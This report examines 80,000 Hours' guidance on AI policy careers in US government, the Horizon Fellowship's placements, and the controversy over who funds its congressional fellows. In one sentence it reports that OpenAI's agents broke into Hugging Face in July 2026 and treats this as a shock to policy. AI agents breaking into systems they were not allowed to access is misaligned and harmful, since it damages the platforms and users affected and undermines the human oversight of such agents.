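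80,000 Hours lists three ways someone could accidentally make things worse. They could tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for opponents to dismiss. They could give the false impression that the risks are under control. Or they could suppress technology that would have been very beneficial.

The first danger is hard to avoid because many influential jobs are partisan. Congressional jobs almost always are, and so are political appointments in the executive branch. A past job with one party, or even a donation to it, can rule a person out of many jobs with the other. Each person may be right to choose a party, since neutrality would close off much of the work. But if most people concerned about AI risk choose the same one, together they will produce the politicisation that 80,000 Hours warns about. The review leaves the choice to individual judgement, but it may need some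 coordination.

False reassurance is a subtler problem. An official could run a competent programme for testing AI models and still leave ministers or the public thinking that any model that passes is safe. Good work makes this more likely because it gives people more reason to trust the programme.

80,000 Hours recommends ruling out actions that might have a very bad effect, learning from experienced people, and not taking on more than one's abilities and influence allow. It also says officials need to be comfortable not knowing whether their work does any good. This advice is sensible but harder to follow in a hurry. The older path description gave people several years to learn before they pushed for anything, and someone who expects the decisive moment in 2028 does not have that long.

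### What happened in 2026

Events in June 2026 tested the claim that government matters for AI. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any requirement for a licence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The result looks a lot like a licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer.

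After this, it is hard to argue that the US government is a bystander. 80,000 Hours had identified relevant institutions seven months earlier, in its November 2025 guide. The guide stressed how fast the White House can act and cited the export powers of a Commerce Department bureau as an example of a formal power. The gap between the order's wording and what Commerce did also supports the later emphasis on implementation, because someone who had only helped to draft the word "voluntary" would not have achieved much.

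But these events are much weaker evidence that an individual official matters, because they do not show whether anyone below the political leadership influenced the decision, or whether another person in the same post would have acted differently. It is also unclear whether withdrawing two models for less than three weeks made anybody safer. An official who contributed to the withdrawal may have reduced a serious risk or helped set a precedent for arbitrary power over companies.

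In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. In *How the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned against expecting strong AI laws immediately. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and tough rules do not have that much support. He thought Congress could still pass measures that both parties like, such as protection for AI whistleblowers. It could also question company staff under oath and use funding bills to expand the federal centre that is likely to regulate AI, which has only about $15 million a year.

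Congressional staff do much of the work on bills and hearings, so the election made some of their jobs more valuable. It also showed how much party lock-in can matter. A Republican staffer who had been in the majority since 2025 was about to lose most of the influence that came with it. A Democratic staffer gained influence but would still have little chance of a political appointment in the executive branch before 2029.

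Wiblin thinks seriously slowing the race will probably take another shock at least as bad as July's, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wants people to work out proposals before that happens. As in the earlier argument about policy windows, people who already have the knowledge and contacts would have an advantage.

### The objection to narrowing

*Why More EAs Should Work in Government*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that effective altruists undervalue government jobs across their causes, including global health and farmed animals. It acknowledges that 80,000 Hours recommends government service for AI, biosecurity and nuclear safety, but argues that government work in general is neglected.

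Governments decide how much to spend on foreign aid and what farmers may do to animals, and an official who cares about either could do more good than the person who would otherwise hold the job. The job board page for the UK government still mentions international development, animal welfare and climate change as problems civil servants can help with.

80,000 Hours focuses on AI because it thinks AI presents the world's most serious and urgent challenges, according to its home page, *We’ll help you find a role that shapes the future*. Its *Half-year update* (2026) announced a new edition of its career guide for that May, with a chapter on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society. If AI is the most pressing issue, an adviser with limited staff can do more good by helping one more person into AI policy than into farm policy, even if both are good careers.

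When 80,000 Hours announced the shift in strategy, it called the change a bet that might fail. It recognised that people could disagree about how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and that others could share its views on AI but still think the organisation would do more good by covering many problems, as it used to.

The second disagreement is more interesting because 80,000 Hours has not shown that other policy careers are worse. In *Policy careers focused on other pressing global issues*, 80,000 Hours says it expects that many of those aimed at the long-term future could have as much impact as its highest-priority paths. It lists them lower because it has not learned enough about them, and it describes its investigation as shallow. An organisation that concentrates on AI is unlikely to investigate them further, so they could stay low on the list however good they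 are.

The newer guidance is more useful than the profile for readers who already agree with 80,000 Hours about AI and can work in the United States, because it names the offices, the likely delays and the ways to do harm. The profile is still the better starting point for someone who wants to work on animal welfare in London or pandemics in Madrid, though they will have to find most of the details themselves.

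## Did the advice move people into AI policy?

80,000 Hours helped build a route into AI policy, and some people have taken it. It is much harder to say how many of them would have entered the field anyway, and no study isolates the profile's effect.

### From an article to a job

In its 2026 review of AI policy careers in the US government, 80,000 Hours offers free one-on-one advice, which can include introductions to employers, funders and mentors. It also links to its job board, recommends a six-day course in AI governance, and calls fellowships "among the best entryways into policy work". It says that people breaking into a new policy area in Washington often have 20 or 30 informal conversations first.

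The review also recommends a careers website from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them get policy jobs. 80,000 Hours' job board page *Horizon Institute for Public Service* links Horizon's vacancies to three 80,000 Hours articles on AI. Someone still unsure can try a short event. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026) advertised a three-day workshop on AI policy careers that August.

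The data scientist might then apply for the Horizon Fellowship. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's announcement, which set a deadline of 30 August 2026 for the 2027 fellowship. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, look for a host organisation in April and May, and typically start work in the summer, most of a year after applying.

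The host can be a federal agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank. A fellow with three or more years of relevant experience earns $130,000 for a twelve-month term and may be able to renew it. Junior fellows earn less, stay for six months and can go only to think tanks. Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work.

### What 80,000 Hours counts

According to 80,000 Hours' *Work with us*, over 10 million people have read its work, and more than 3,000 have said they significantly changed their career plans as a result, or about one for every 3,300 readers. Many readers probably saw only one page, and some people who changed their plans presumably never said so.

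80,000 Hours gives no date for either total and does not break them down by article or career. The 3,000 could include people who went into AI research or took a job at a charity. The totals are evidence about the organisation as a whole, and they don't show how many people the profile moved or how many went into AI policy.

According to notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours found plan changes at the time through online surveys and by asking the people it advised. For the most valuable ones, it spoke to the person, wrote a case study and typically asked donors and relevant organisations to estimate the value of the move. It lowered a plan change's rating if the person did not follow through. The method is fairly careful, but it relies on people guessing what they would have done otherwise, and someone who has just had free help may give 80,000 Hours too much credit.

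Credit is also hard to divide when several organisations help the same person. In an invented example from 80,000 Hours, one group spends 49 hours helping a woman change her career, and another spends one hour. Each group can claim the whole change as its own counterfactual impact if she needed both, but neither can claim any of it if either would have been enough. Someone who read 80,000 Hours, took a course and then won a fellowship could therefore count in full towards three organisations' results, and adding those results together would overstate the total.

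The notes also suggest that an article rarely changes a career by itself. People typically read the material for several years first, and almost all of the most valuable changes involved in-person contact with the staff or the wider movement. In 2019, 80,000 Hours advised only about 200 people and could speak to about a fifth of those who applied, which means far more people could read the profile than discuss it with an adviser.

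Many of the people who changed their plans already had some connection to effective altruism. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people how they had first heard of the organisation. All of them had made changes in the rating band that includes entry-level policy jobs. Eight had found 80,000 Hours through the effective altruism community, and three through the philosopher Peter Singer. The group is small, but some of them might well have found similar work without 80,000 Hours.

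There is better evidence that 80,000 Hours influences the effective altruism movement in general. In 2020 it reported that, according to a survey of effective altruists, it had become the biggest way people found out about the movement and got involved. But getting involved can mean donating or joining a student group, so the survey does not show how many people took jobs in AI policy.

### Two people who changed course

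Two case studies in the 2018 notes are close to the profile's subject. Caleb W was advising the New Zealand government on issues such as housing and transport when he applied for advice in 2017. He already wanted to reduce existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future, but did not know how. 80,000 Hours discussed British and American degrees with him, pointed him to its research on the British civil service and introduced him to people who worked there. He went to Georgetown University for a master's in security studies and hoped to work with the US policy community afterwards.

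Caleb thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would have been on this path without 80,000 Hours. He would probably have taken a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or stayed in its government, still aiming to reduce existential risk. So the advice probably improved his prospects, but he was already a policy official with much the same goal when he received it. He also applied a year before 80,000 Hours put government work on its 2018 list of categories.

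Carina Prunkl made a bigger career change. She had a doctorate from Oxford in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. She learned about AI governance by reading 80,000 Hours, and its advisers pointed her to a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where she then studied the ethics and governance of AI.

Her case is good evidence that the website and the advisers together can bring someone into AI governance, although she went into research, not government. 80,000 Hours wrote both accounts and chose which stories to publish. That year, it also listed as a problem that it was hard to know whether it had a reproducible process for causing the most valuable changes.

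### Where Horizon's fellows went

The Horizon Fellowship began as a programme of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with close links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy supported 15 people in the first class, all working on AI or biosecurity policy. One of them, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, went from the National Academies to the Center for Health Security.

The programme has grown a lot since then. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022 and that it was training and placing another 35. By July it described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Their hosts have included the White House, the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist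 Party.

Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) quotes Horizon's review of 2025, in which Horizon said its programmes had enabled over 150 people to move into technology policy. This larger figure covers more than the fellowship. Horizon also runs events, gives individual advice and has a part-time programme that offers career grants of up to $100,000.

Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation for donors, gave an earlier figure of 100%. But people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and some of the unsuccessful applicants presumably found policy jobs too. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test of the fellowship's effect.

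None of these figures tells us how many fellows had read 80,000 Hours or how many applied because of it. The job board links show that 80,000 Hours sends people towards Horizon, but not that it was responsible for Horizon's placements.

### Jobs the movement already knows

The close connection with Horizon is relevant to an older complaint that 80,000 Hours favours jobs its own community already knows about. Its small team gained its knowledge from inside effective altruism, so it rarely misses a vacancy at effective altruist organisations but may never hear of an equally good job elsewhere.

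The complaint became more heated around 2019, when many effective altruists were struggling to get jobs at the movement's own organisations. Some had heard that the movement had "talent gaps" and assumed that capable people would find work easily. 80,000 Hours had already tried to correct this in November 2018 by explaining that the gaps were in specific skills, and that there were also important gaps in policy and academia.

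80,000 Hours also argues that it has to specialise. Its staff looked through 20,000 job listings in 2019 and posted 1,000 of them. For 2020 it planned to spend at least half its effort on people who might enter a priority path and about a fifth on a wider range of roles and problems. It encouraged other groups to help the people it couldn't. This division of labour is reasonable as long as readers know about it, but 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was.

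The profile partly answers the complaint, since Congress and the civil service are not part of effective altruism. But someone who gets to Congress through Horizon has still used a programme started with the movement's money. 80,000 Hours may recommend Horizon because it is good at placing people, but it would also probably hear about Horizon sooner than about an equally good programme with no links to the movement.

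### The argument over who pays

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy and Horizon. It found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

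Some critics thought this network would make Congress worry about the wrong things. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might act on AI only once before its attention moved on. A spokesperson for RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. That is true, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern about the limited attention of Congress.

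Other critics objected to how the fellows were funded. Federal law allows a nonprofit to pay the salary of someone working in Congress or a federal agency. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Raji argued that one policy under discussion, a licence for companies working on advanced AI, would entrench the firms that could afford to comply.

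Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in selecting or placing fellows. It also said that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

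The reply about screening does not settle the matter. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity. Horizon could also attract like-minded people without asking what they believed. Effective altruism's opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading of global catastrophic risks.

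Several host offices said their fellows did not set policy. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time.

These replies are awkward for 80,000 Hours, because its case for junior jobs depends partly on decision makers deferring to experts. If they do defer, a supervisor with little technical knowledge may accept most of what a fellow drafts, and the critics have a point. If supervision keeps fellows to their hosts' priorities, there is less to worry about but also less reason to take the job. Supervision probably limits fellows' influence without eliminating it, as it does for civil servants working under ministers.

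The funding has broadened since the first grant of about $3 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $6.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy donors, and the filings do not identify those donors. This lends some support to critics who wanted fuller disclosure.

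In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked the fellows to restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not reply when asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. The bill is weak evidence of a fellow's influence because many national security conservatives want such controls anyway.

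The Washington Examiner also reported that Jason Matheny, who in 2017 had urged effective altruists to join the government, later founded a Georgetown think tank where Zwetsloot worked. Matheny also sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. But Horizon served both parties: the Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

The movement became a political target despite that balance. In September 2026, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher AI rules. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, opponents of regulation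 were using these attacks to discredit wider public anxiety about AI. Effective altruists were an easy target because most of them leaned left (70% in a 2024 survey).

After this, it is hard to believe that the network had taken over Washington, or at least the executive branch, though it evidently still had enough influence to be worth attacking. Two months earlier, Horizon had listed the same department, under its newer name, the Department of War, as a place where its alumni worked. A visible link to effective altruism could now count against someone who wants a job there.

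Both sides agree that Washington is short of technical staff. Congress had its own advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until 1995, when House Speaker Newt Gingrich shut it down. Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the office in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and says that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 350 lobbyists, compared with the 15 congressional fellows in the Examiner's count.

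A public office would provide expertise without raising the question of what a donor wants in return. Zwetsloot also said he would prefer permanent in-house experts, and hoped that programmes like Horizon's would one day not be needed. Until Congress pays for enough experts of its own, its members will often have to rely on lobbyists or on fellows paid by someone else.
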